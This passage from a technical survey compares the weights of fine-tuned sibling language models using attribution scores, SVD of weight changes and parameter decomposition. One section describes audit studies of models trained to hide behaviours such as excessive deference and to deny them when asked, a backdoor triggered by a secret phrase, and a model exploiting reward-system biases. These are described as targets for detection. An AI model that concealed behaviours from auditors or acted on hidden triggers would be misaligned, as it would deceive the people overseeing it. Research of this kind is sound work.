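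Ranking layers by the size of their gradients succeeded just over 60% of the time, and for Pythia it was barely better than guessing. Swapping layers with a second model, fine-tuned from the same base on the correct labels, was very accurate. Dankers and Titov warn that the test favours swapping because the planted change follows layer boundaries exactly. Their gradient score also left out the weight change, so its results are weak evidence about scores that include that change.

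The natural next step would be to fine-tune all the weights of siblings A and B on ordinary data, and to train an extra fact into known rows of A only. A good comparison should rank those rows near the top of the list of differences. No study covered here has tried this with rows or neurons.

### Three ways of fine-tuning on building rules

*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity to directly compare three fine-tuned versions of one model. The model is a LLaMA with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to turn building regulations into Python scripts that check compliance with them. One version used full fine-tuning, one used LoRA, and one used QLoRA, which stores the frozen base weights in 4 bits each.

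Each word in a rule, except common words such as "the", had a score equal to the drop in the log-probability of the correct script when that word was deleted. Each model thus had one vector of word scores per rule. The cosine similarity between the models' vectors was averaged over 79 test rules.

| Pair | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| QLoRA and LoRA | 0.451 |
| QLoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.288 |
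| LoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.293 |

The two LoRA versions were significantly more similar to each other than either was to the fully fine-tuned model (p < 0.001). Shi and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning produces different, more focused attribution patterns. They base the claim about focus on a visual inspection of a few rules. Counting the words needed to cover half of the total attribution would be a better test.

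The p-value shows that the ordering is consistent across rules, but not that it would hold in another training run, because there was only one run per method. If two fully fine-tuned models with different seeds had a similarity of only 0.29, the low figures could reflect variation between runs of full fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also report no split-half check or shuffled baseline. If most words help the prediction, shuffling one model's scores among the words would still leave a positive similarity, so part of the 0.288 may come from this.

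Another comparison in the same study gives more reason for caution. On 15 rules, the QLoRA version of the 3B LLaMA model had a similarity of 0.355 with a QLoRA version of Mistral 7B. That is higher than the similarity between the QLoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of the LLaMA model, although the two comparisons used different sets of rules.

Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the size of the scores. For a rule about discharge pipes, all three fine-tuned versions relied on phrases such as "vertical bends", but the scores were higher under full fine-tuning and LoRA than under QLoRA. Cosine similarity can't show whether a difference in confidence caused this.

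The study scores input words, so it doesn't show which parameters the three models rely on. Models with the same word scores can use different weights, just as the two versions of the two-weight network give the same output for every input. A low similarity between word scores doesn't show which layers or matrices differ either. Finding out would require merging the adapters and scoring the weights of all three models on the same rules and scripts. For QLoRA, it would also require choosing whether to measure changes from the original base weights or from their 4-bit versions. Measuring from the original weights would count rounding errors as changes made by fine-tuning.

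## Weight directions and components as shared units

A list of high-scoring weights, neurons or heads is a good summary only if each mechanism uses just a few of them. Suppose maths training changes one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in model A so that the word "couples" adds a certain vector to the output. If the input pattern for "couples" and the output vector are both spread evenly over their coordinates, the change affects all 16.8 million entries, and the top 1% of rows account for only 1% of its effect. But those two vectors, which contain 8,192 numbers in total, describe the change completely.

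Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about whole networks in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. A fact such as the colour of the sky might involve neurons in several layers and still correspond to a single vector in the space of all parameters. Comparing two fine-tuned models using these vectors could give a shorter list of shared units than matching them neuron by neuron.

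### Directions of a weight change

Let $\Delta = W_A - W_0$ be the weight change of one matrix in model A. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes it as a sum:

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the $v_i$. Each term is a *weight direction*. For an input $x$, it adds $\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$ to the matrix's output, so $v_i$ determines which inputs activate it and $u_i$ determines the direction of what it adds.

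A direction can have an attribution score like any other unit. If $Z$ is the gradient of the target quantity with respect to the matrix, then

$$\sum_{j,k}\Delta_{jk}Z_{jk} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i^\top Z\,v_i$$

The left side is gradient times weight change, summed over the whole matrix. The directions therefore divide up the same total as the individual entries, usually with far fewer terms in a LoRA model. Since SVD is applied to the merged change, it doesn't matter which of the many possible pairs of LoRA factors produced that change.

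The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how far fine-tuning moved the matrix along direction $i$, regardless of the prompt. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compared models trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with their base models, and found that the leading directions often correspond to newly learned behaviours. In one model with a *backdoor* (a behaviour that a secret phrase triggers), they show a direction that separates prompts with the phrase from prompts without it, but this direction has only the twelfth-largest singular value in its matrix. For a particular prediction, it is therefore safer to rank directions by attribution score than by singular value.

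### How much does the largest direction contain?

The clearest evidence that behaviours concentrate in a few directions comes from auditing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and to deny it when asked. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests whether keeping only the largest direction of each matrix's weight change exposes these behaviours.

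*svd on weight differences for model auditing* appears to describe the same experiment and gives more detail. The truncated models answered 15 prompts that invited them to confess. An AI investigator read the answers and made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. Success rates were 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations.

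The proposed explanation is that the largest direction contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training to deny it. The post describes this as unverified. One reason to doubt it is that the two groups already differed before any denial training, when 59% of the first group's answers were confessions, compared with 10.5% of the second group's. Truncation also makes the total weight change smaller, which could weaken denial wherever it is stored. Shrinking the full change by the same amount, without truncating it, would test this.

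The changes were concentrated by one common measure, the *stable rank*, which is the sum of all $\sigma_i^2$ divided by $\sigma_1^2$. It was mostly between 1 and 2 in the example adapter. But a low stable rank doesn't mean that a matrix has learned only one thing. Suppose fine-tuning adds two equally strong mechanisms:

$$\Delta = a\,e_1^\top + b\,e_2^\top, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad b = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

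The first mechanism writes $a$ in response to input 1, and the second writes $b$ in response to input 2. Because $a$ and $b$ are not perpendicular, SVD can't return them separately. Its largest direction responds equally to both inputs and writes a multiple of $a + b$. The squared singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, so the stable rank is 1.25, although there are two mechanisms.

Models with several behaviours also need more directions. In a model trained to exploit 52 biases in its reward system, the same truncation revealed none of the biases with one direction per matrix and only three with two directions. Even for a single behaviour, the choice of matrix may matter. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used an SVD-based score to look for backdoored models and got an average AUROC (the chance of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one) of 0.456, slightly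 worse than guessing. This doesn't directly contradict Zhong and Raghunathan's result, because the test used only the query and value matrices, while they used the attention and MLP output matrices.

To compare a direction in model A with one in its sibling, model B, one can take the cosine similarity of the two rank-one matrices, which is $(u_A\cdot u_B)(v_A\cdot v_B)$. Two directions that produce nearly the same output in response to different inputs get a low score. For example, if the output vectors have a similarity of 0.9 and the input vectors 0.1, the result is 0.09.

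### Shared and unique parts

Comparing directions one at a time fails if the siblings use the same small space but divide it differently. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, compare the spaces as wholes. Let the columns of $U_A$ be all the output vectors $u_i$ with nonzero singular values in model A's change, and define $U_B$ likewise. The matrices

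$$P_A = U_A U_A^\top, \qquad P_B = U_B U_B^\top$$

project any vector onto the outputs that each change can produce. A vector in both spaces passes through both projections unaltered, so it is an eigenvector of $P_A P_B$ with eigenvalue 1. In general the eigenvalues are squared cosines of the angles between the spaces. Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an angle below about 23 degrees. Projecting each weight change onto the shared directions gives its shared part, and the remainder is its unique part.

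Here is an example with three outputs and two inputs:

$$\Delta_A = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Model A's change can produce any combination of outputs 1 and 2. Model B's can produce equal amounts of outputs 1 and 2, plus any amount of output 3. The product of the projections is

$$P_A P_B = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

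It has one eigenvalue of 1, with eigenvector $(1,1,0)$, and two of 0. This matrix is also the projection onto the shared direction, so multiplying each change by it splits off the shared part:

$$\Delta_A = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{unique}}, \qquad \Delta_B = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{unique}}$$

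Both models have learned to raise outputs 1 and 2 together in response to input 1, and the effect is stronger in model A. The method would still classify $(1,1,0)$ as shared if model B's two columns were swapped, so that input 2 raised these outputs instead. Reversing the sign of $\Delta_B$ would also leave the projections unchanged, although the two models would then push the outputs in opposite directions. The cosine similarity of the two shared parts distinguishes these cases, because it is 1 in the original example, 0 after the swap and −1 after the reversal. Repeating the projection analysis on the input vectors $v_i$ would miss the swap here, because each model's change responds to both inputs before and after the swap.

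Full fine-tuning causes another difficulty, because a square matrix's change can have full rank. Its outputs then span the entire space, and the projection onto them is the identity. By this definition, two such changes share everything, however unrelated they are. Even two changes of rank 3,000 in a space of 4,096 dimensions must share at least $3{,}000 + 3{,}000 - 4{,}096 = 1{,}904$ dimensions. Two unrelated rank-16 adapters would have an average squared cosine of only 16/4,096, or 0.4%. The method therefore suits LoRA siblings better. Fully fine-tuned siblings first need a cut-off on the singular values, and the result will depend on the cut-off chosen.

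Damirchi and colleagues tested their method on real fine-tuned versions of one model, though they used it to edit models, not to explain predictions. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on toxic text, then removed from the resulting weight change whatever it shared with seven other fine-tuned versions, including ones trained on physics books and general instructions. Subtracting the remaining unique part from the base model lowered its score on a toxicity benchmark from 79.1 to 32.1. Subtracting the whole change lowered it only to 73.1 and did more damage to reasoning and general knowledge. The method isolated the toxic part better when it compared more versions, so what counts as unique depends on which other models are available.

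They also fine-tuned CLIP on a range of image datasets and combined the weight changes from all but one to improve accuracy on the one left out. Across ten datasets, average accuracy was 46.7% for the base model, 58.3% with the complete changes, 61.5% with only the shared parts and 55.3% with only the unique parts. The shared parts carried more transferable knowledge, but the unique parts still raised accuracy by 8.6 points, perhaps because training used data from the target task to choose how much of each change to add.

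### Components that sum to the weights

Directions of a weight change leave out everything that fine-tuning didn't alter, including most of the machinery behind the panda answer. SVD also ignores how the network uses a matrix. *Parameter decomposition* addresses both problems by splitting all of a model's weights into *parameter components*:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

Many sets of vectors sum to the network's parameters, so the methods look for a set in which each component is simple and the network needs only a few components for any one input.

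| Method | How it finds the components an input needs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| APD (2025) | Gradient attributions | Toy networks |
| SPD (2025) | Learned predictions, with random removal | Toy networks |
| VPD (2026) | Learned predictions, with random and adversarial removal | 67 million parameters, four layers |
| ASPD (2026) | Features of the activations | One matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model |

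Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to score every component, adds up only the highest-scoring ones, and trains them to reproduce the original network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one whose functions were spread across layers.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three limitations of APD. Each component has as many parameters as the network, so decomposing an 8-billion-parameter model into 1,000 components would mean storing 8 trillion numbers. The user has to choose in advance how many components an input needs. Gradient attributions are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

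Their replacement, SPD, builds each component from just two vectors in one matrix, as in SVD, but the vectors need not be perpendicular and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. (The SPD and VPD papers call these pieces subcomponents, which one can later group into larger components.) A small trained network predicts each piece's *causal importance* $g$ for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a random number

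$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

and requires the output to stay the same. A component with $g = 1$ always stays in full, while one with $g = 0$ may be present to any degree. A penalty on $g$ pushes the predictions towards zero, so a component keeps a high value only if removing it would change the output. SPD recovered the mechanisms of APD's toy networks and of two harder ones.

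Random removal rarely tests the most damaging combinations of components. For example, two components might cancel each other, so that removing only one does harm but removing both does not. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added adversarial removal to VPD. This step uses gradient ascent to find the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most harm. They applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a small language model. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available components were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

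The VPD analysis of attention shows why heads can be poor units. In the model's second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and a standard analysis would attribute that behavior to the head. VPD found one query component and one key component that together direct attention to recent tokens, and both span several heads. Removing their joint contribution destroyed this attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it.

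The decomposition is an approximation. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Running it on only the components with nonzero importance raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its pretraining compute. The components that VPD marks as unimportant are also not safe to remove in every combination. Adversarial search caused a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. If two fine-tuned siblings differ on a prompt by less than the decomposition's own error, its components can't reliably explain the difference.

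In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) try to decompose larger models with Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). It trains components to reproduce the output of one matrix instead of the whole network, and switches each component on and off together with a feature of the activations. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. A language-model judge was given five text examples, four of which activated the same component, and had to pick out the other one. On Gemma-2-2B it succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD's components and 20% with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. However, ASPD drops VPD's requirement that the components sum to the original weights, so subtracting one sibling's components from the other's might not account for the whole difference in weights.

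### Fine-tuning with a single number

If components are real mechanisms, changing one should have a limited and predictable effect. In 2026, a researcher at Goodfire, the company behind VPD, tested this by fine-tuning the 67-million-parameter model, training only multipliers on its existing components. The researcher wanted to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its ability to predict English.

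The first attempt rescaled 16 components that seemed related to German. With very little German training text, this damaged English less than LoRA did, but as the amount of text grew, LoRA came to do less damage. According to their automatically generated labels, most of the components concerned foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone. Rescaling just that component worked better. It took about four German tokens to reduce the model to guessing on German, with little damage to English, while LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 4 each needed 32. The best solutions gave the component a negative multiplier, which reversed its effect.

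The side effects on other languages are more informative. The training objective mistakenly protected only English. LoRA usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian badly too, while the single multiplier left French and Spanish almost unchanged but harmed Italian, apparently because the component also responds to Italian text despite its label. A LoRA adapter confined to the component's matrix still badly damaged all three languages, so choosing the right matrix was not enough to protect them.

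The comparison of training data is not entirely fair, as the researcher acknowledges, because the decomposition and the labels that picked out the component had already used German text. The four tokens therefore count only the data used in the last step. The researcher also didn't compare the decomposition with other interpretability methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which would have had the same advantage. Still, the earlier use of German text doesn't by itself explain why French and Spanish survived. Their survival is reasonable evidence that the component is a more specific unit than a matrix.

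### Two routes to comparing siblings

Two siblings fine-tuned in this way would be easy to compare, because a list of multipliers would fully describe each one. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't restricted like this, which leaves two possible ways to compare siblings. None of the studies here has tried either on siblings, or even on a base model and one descendant. Cao and colleagues propose "parameter diffing" between a base model and a fine-tuned one but leave it for future work.

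One route is to decompose only the base model and describe both weight changes in terms of its components. If the base matrix is a sum of components $u_c v_c^\top$, we can look for the multipliers $a_c$ that best fit model A's change:

$$\Delta_A = \sum_c a_c\,u_c v_c^\top + R_A$$

Here $R_A$ is the part that the components can't express. Doing the same for model B gives two lists with matching entries, so they need no further alignment. Comparing them would show which existing mechanisms each sibling has strengthened or weakened.

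New mechanisms would end up in the remainder. For example, suppose the base matrix has two components, one connecting input 1 to output 1 and the other connecting input 2 to output 2:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_A = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Model A has strengthened the first component, so its multipliers are $(0.5, 0)$ and its remainder is zero. Model B has learned a new connection from input 2 to output 1. Its multipliers are $(0, 0)$, the same as if fine-tuning had changed nothing, and its whole change is in the remainder $R_B$.

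The remainder could be large. VPD's decomposition has about 1,600 components per matrix on average, while even the smallest matrices have 589,824 entries, so the components would capture only about 0.3% of the squared size of a random change. Fine-tuning isn't random and may well reuse existing mechanisms, but a comparison has to report the size of the remainder for the multipliers to be trusted. It also has to measure each component's importance in both siblings on the prompt, because the multipliers describe only what changed.

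The other route is to decompose both models jointly, using one set of components with a separate strength for each model:

$$W_A \approx \sum_c a_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad W_B \approx \sum_c b_c\,u_c v_c^\top$$

In the example, the joint decomposition could add a third component for the connection from input 2 to output 1, with strength 0 in model A and 0.5 in model B. It could instead merge model B's two connections to output 1 into one component that only B uses, and give model A a separate one. Both decompositions add up exactly to each model's weights, but in the second the two models no longer share a component for output 1. Training could find either one, depending on the objective and the inputs.

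Work on crosscoders, which learn joint features from activations instead of weights, suggests that this is a practical problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model with known shared and exclusive factors, where an apparent property of the exclusive features appeared or disappeared depending on the dictionary size and the number of factors. A sensible control is to jointly decompose two identical copies of one fine-tuned model, because any component that appears in only one copy is an artefact.

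Joint training may also miss small differences. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by 1% of its norm, ignoring the change adds a squared reconstruction error of only 0.01% of the matrix's squared norm. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that ordinary crosscoders work poorly on narrow fine-tuning and adds a loss term that favours directions that differ between the models. A joint parameter decomposition would probably need a similar term.

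The two Llama siblings are too large for a complete test for now, at more than 100 times the size of VPD's largest model. The 67-million-parameter model is a better place to start. One could make two siblings from it, strengthen a known component in both, and train a new connection into only one, then check whether each route classifies the two changes correctly.

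## What comparisons have shown about fine-tuning

Nobody has yet compared parameter components in two fine-tuned versions of one model, so the evidence on what fine-tuning does to a network comes from coarser units, such as matrix rows, heads, whole MLPs and the connections between them. Most studies choose these units by their activations, which are only indirect evidence about parameters because they also depend on earlier layers. A connection between two components can likewise grow stronger because the first one outputs a larger vector, even if fine-tuning did not change the weights of the second.

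### Siblings change in the same channels

Jin and colleagues compared three models fine-tuned from LLaMA-2-13B: WizardMath for maths, Tulu-2-DPO for science, and WizardLM, an instruction-following model, for programming. They ran each fine-tuned model and the base model on 1,500 English problems per subject and measured how much each channel's activation differed from its value in the base model. They kept the 1% of channels that differed most, about 25,800, and compared these lists across the fine-tuned models.

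Two such lists would share 1% of their channels by chance, but the actual overlap was high for every subject and every pair of fine-tuned versions. Jin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses and reweights channels that already supported an ability in the pretrained model.

The overlap is good evidence that siblings change in the same places, but weak evidence that those places have to do with maths or programming. The next table shows the overlap between the lists for different subjects within one sibling.

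| Sibling, compared with the base | Maths and science | Maths and code | Science and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 | 89.1% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| WizardLM | 82.4% | 81.8% | 86.0% |
| WizardMath | 89.4% | 85.9% | 89.2% |

WizardMath's list for maths is nearly the same as its list for code, so two fine-tuned versions of a model could share a "maths" list without sharing anything specific to maths. One possible reason is that a channel whose activations are usually around 100 will probably shift more under almost any fine-tuning than one whose activations are around 0.1. Jin and colleagues suggest that many of the top channels are in the output layer, which every subject uses. Dividing each difference by the channel's usual activation size would test the first explanation, and leaving out the output layer would test the second.

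In the Qwen2.5 models, the lists depend much more on the prompt, as the low overlap between English and Arabic maths showed earlier. The sibling comparison there has a different weakness. One list comes from the maths model minus the general instruction model, and the other from the programming model minus the same instruction model. Let $e_M$, $e_C$ and $e_I$ be the amounts by which the maths, coding and instruction models differ from their common base in one channel. The two differences are

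$$e_M - e_I \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_C - e_I$$

If the three amounts are independent and have equal variance $\sigma^2$, each difference has variance $2\sigma^2$. The two differences share $e_I$, so their covariance is $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is 0.5. The lists would therefore overlap well above chance even if maths and programming training had nothing in common. The LLaMA comparison avoids this problem because it subtracts the base model itself.

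### Moving the channels from one sibling to another

Jin and colleagues also shifted one model's weights towards those of a sibling. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is much worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at science questions in languages other than English and Chinese. For each of nine such languages, the researchers selected the 1% of channels whose activations on science problems differed most between the two models. Together these channels hold 4.73% of the parameters. The researchers then moved the corresponding rows of the maths model 40% of the way towards the general model's values.

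| Model | Science, nine languages | Maths, English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Maths model | 12.3% | 88.2% |
| Maths model with selected rows moved | 16.0% | 87.4% |
| Maths model plus a scaled copy of the whole weight difference | 13.4% | 87.6% |
| General model | 25.5% | 78.0% |

Swapping the selected rows closes 28% of the gap in science and lowers the maths score by less than a point. This is one of the few experiments to swap weights directly between two fine-tuned versions of one model, and it supports the idea that a small share of the rows can account for part of a difference in behaviour.

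It is less clear what the moved rows contribute. The science questions come from GPQA, a benchmark with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The general model does no better than that, and the maths model does much worse, presumably because it often fails to give a usable answer. The moved rows may have restored the tendency to choose an option in the right language and format without improving knowledge of science.

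The experiment also needs a control that moves the same number of randomly chosen rows by the same 40%. The closest comparison is with DARE, a merging method that keeps a random subset of weight changes and scales them up to make up for those it drops. When DARE keeps 1% of the changes, it multiplies each by 100, and the model breaks down. Because the scaling is so large, this failure doesn't show whether the selected rows were special.

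Brief fine-tuning on 1,500 examples per language and subject gives somewhat better evidence. After this fine-tuning, a model with transferred rows reached 19.2% in science and 85.0% in maths, compared with 16.7% and 81.2% for the unaltered maths model. The best rival merge reached 17.4% in science. This version of the transfer used more rows and moved them further, so it does not test the same 4.73%.

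Jin and colleagues also tried a transfer with the LLaMA siblings, merging all three into one model. The merged model averaged 41.8% over maths, science and code, compared with 41.6% for adding the scaled weight changes. But here they kept 90% of the channels for each ability, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the top 1% of channels matter.

### How many weights move, and how many matter

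The lists above rank channels by activation. Ranking the same channels by how far their weights moved gives different lists, and the overlap between the two kinds of list depends on the model. Among the LLaMA siblings, they share 9% to 10% of their channels in WizardMath, 19% to 20% in Tulu-2-DPO and 30% to 36% in WizardLM. The Qwen overlap of 3.8% to 5.6% quoted at the start is also low for that pair of models, which reaches 21.7% on Hungarian maths. The size of a weight change therefore gives some information about where activations will differ, but the overlap for one fine-tuning recipe is a poor predictor of the overlap for another.

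A related claim is that fine-tuning changes only a small part of the network. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) cites *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that fine-tuning only a sparse subset of parameters can match a full update.

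The number of weights that appear to have changed in each fine-tuned version depends partly on the number format. Bfloat16, a common format for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values between 1/64 and 1/32 are 0.000122 apart. If fine-tuning moves a weight of about 0.02 by 0.00005, which is less than half that spacing, the saved weight rounds back to its base value and appears unchanged. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are only 0.0000076 apart, so a change of the same size shows up in the saved weight.

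Rounding can also make two fine-tuned versions of a model look alike. Both inherit the sizes of their weights from the base model, so in both, large weights will tend to look unchanged and small weights will tend to look changed. Two fine-tuning runs with nothing in common could then appear to update the same subnetwork. One could check for this by adding random noise of the same size as the real weight change to the base model, rounding the result, and measuring how much the changed positions still overlap. The arithmetic shows that rounding can produce this pattern, but not how much of any published sparsity it explains.

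Rounding can also prevent training from changing a weight. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models in bfloat16 with a learning rate of 0.00002, which is roughly the most that one step of their optimiser moves a weight. A weight of 0.02 stored only in bfloat16 would never change in steps of that size, because each step would be rounded away. Training software can avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps add up.

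A different kind of experiment fixes in advance which weights may move. In *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) trained models on eight tasks in sequence. Before each task, they scored every weight on the new data, then froze all but the top 0.1%. One version of their method, PIECE, uses the average squared gradient, the empirical Fisher information described earlier. The other divides the size of the average gradient by the square root of that quantity:

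$$S_i = \frac{\left|\,\overline{g_i}\,\right|}{\sqrt{\,\overline{g_i^2} + \xi\,}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$ on one example, the bars denote averages over examples, and $\xi$ is a small constant. The two scores are high for different weights. Gradients of +3 and −3, as in the earlier example, give a Fisher score of 9 but an $S_i$ of 0 because they cancel. Gradients of +0.1 and +0.1 give a Fisher score of only 0.01 but an $S_i$ close to 1 because they have the same sign.

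The table gives results for Llama3-8B after training on all eight tasks, in the first of three task orders. HumanEval measures programming ability, which the model had before this training. MIGU, a rival method, also updates 0.1% of the weights at a time but selects them by the size of their outputs.

| What could change | Average over the eight tasks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 39.2 | 0.0 |
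| 0.1%, by size of output (MIGU) | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.1%, by Fisher score | 50.1 | 29.9 |
| 0.1%, by $S_i$ | 49.1 | 32.3 |

MIGU also lost the model's programming ability, so limiting the number of weights updated was not enough to protect it. The difference in HumanEval holds in all three orders, but the difference on the eight tasks does not hold in the third, where MIGU averaged 44.5, about the same as $S_i$ at 44.8 and well above the Fisher score at 36.1. These results also call for caution because MIGU may choose new weights as training proceeds, in which case more than 0.1% would change in total, and because the main comparison does not include a random 0.1% of weights. Programming ability also survived full fine-tuning fairly well in Qwen3-14B, which trained for only one pass per task.

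Raising the share of updated weights from 0.1% improved learning of the new tasks at first, but results at 5% were worse than at 1%, and forgetting increased. This fits the earlier evidence from trained adapter entries and from grafting that a small, well-chosen set of changes can produce most of an improvement. As in those experiments, the model needs far more weights than the ones that changed.

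### The layers that change most and the layers that matter most

Li and colleagues asked whether the parts of a network that change most in fine-tuning are the parts the fine-tuned model relies on. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. For this part of the study, they compared each fine-tuned model with its base model.

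To measure change, they calculated how far each layer's attention patterns had shifted and how similar its representations were before and after. To measure importance, they used *edge attribution patching*, which scores the connection, or edge, from one component to another. They ran the fine-tuned model on an ordinary prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with the words that express sentiment masked. If $a_v$ is the input to component $v$, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is the size of

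$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v} f(x)\cdot \Delta a_v\big]$$

where $f$ is the target quantity and $\Delta a_v$ is the change in that input when $u$'s contribution comes from the corrupted prompt. This is the activation counterpart of gradient times weight change, and it has the same weaknesses when $f$ is far from linear.

The 400 highest-scoring edges were concentrated in relatively few layers. Li and colleagues measure this concentration with an entropy, which is 1 if importance is spread evenly over all layers and 0 if one layer has all of it. The entropy of importance was 0.40 to 0.74, lower than the entropy of the attention changes in every model and task. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the layers with the most important edges.

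In a check of the edges, replacing the signals of the top 400 with those from the corrupted prompt lowered performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random edges lowered it by 44% to 67%. The ranking is clearly informative, but in most cases replacing random edges did more than half as much damage.

Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The weights may not have changed most there, because the effects of changes in earlier layers accumulate. The study therefore separates changed activations from important connections. The image filters and grafted parameters discussed earlier are more direct evidence about changed weights and important weights, and they support the same conclusion.

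### Overlap and forgetting

If two tasks depend on the same parts of a network, training on one might damage the other. Li and colleagues report evidence that it does, while Wang and colleagues find no relationship between the overlap and the damage.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on a dataset from a different kind of task, such as training on sentiment and testing on translation, for 24 pairs of datasets per model. They report that performance on the second dataset fell further below the base model's when the top 400 edges for the two datasets overlapped more. The published overlaps depend on the direction of training. In GPT-2, the overlap is 45.25% from Yelp reviews to the SST-2 film reviews and 37.25% in the other direction. Two fixed lists of equal length would give the same figure both ways, so at least one list must depend on which fine-tuned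 model produced it. It is unclear from the description whether the compared lists come from two fine-tuned versions of the base model or from one.

Wang and colleagues compared individual weights in a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned on one task after another, so each version was trained from the previous one rather than separately from the same base model. The overlap between the weights selected for two tasks had almost no correlation with the amount of forgetting (0.01 for the Fisher score and −0.04 for $S_i$).

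| | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Connection between components | Single weight |
| Score | Gradient times change in activation | Squared or normalised gradient |
| Weights that training could change | All | 0.1% per task |
| Training | One dataset per model | Eight tasks in sequence |
| Loss measured from | The base model | The score just after learning the task |
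| Reported relationship | Positive in all four models | None |

Any of these differences could matter, and the 0.1% limit probably does. It keeps both the overlap and the forgetting low, and two quantities that hardly vary are unlikely to correlate strongly. The choice of score seems to matter less, because the Fisher score and $S_i$ select quite different weights, yet both gave a correlation near zero. The sample is also small, since eight tasks form only 28 pairs. If each pair counted once, a correlation of zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.37 to 0.37.

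But the disagreement may not need such an explanation, because the results of Li and colleagues are inconsistent across models. Their published table lists the overlap and the change in performance for all 24 pairs. Treating every change as a loss gives Pearson correlations between the two of about 0.55 for Qwen2, 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, −0.06 for GPT-2 and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues report 0.5 for GPT-2. These values would be different if some of the listed changes were gains, so they do not refute the reported relationship, but they make it too uncertain to count as a firm result, even for one kind of unit, one score and one set of tasks.

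There is also a mathematical reason not to expect overlap alone to predict forgetting. Suppose training on the first task moves weight $i$ by $\delta_i$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the second task's loss $L_2$, and the Fisher information $F_{ii}$ stands in for its curvature, the change in that loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_2 \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_i F_{ii}\,\delta_i^2$$

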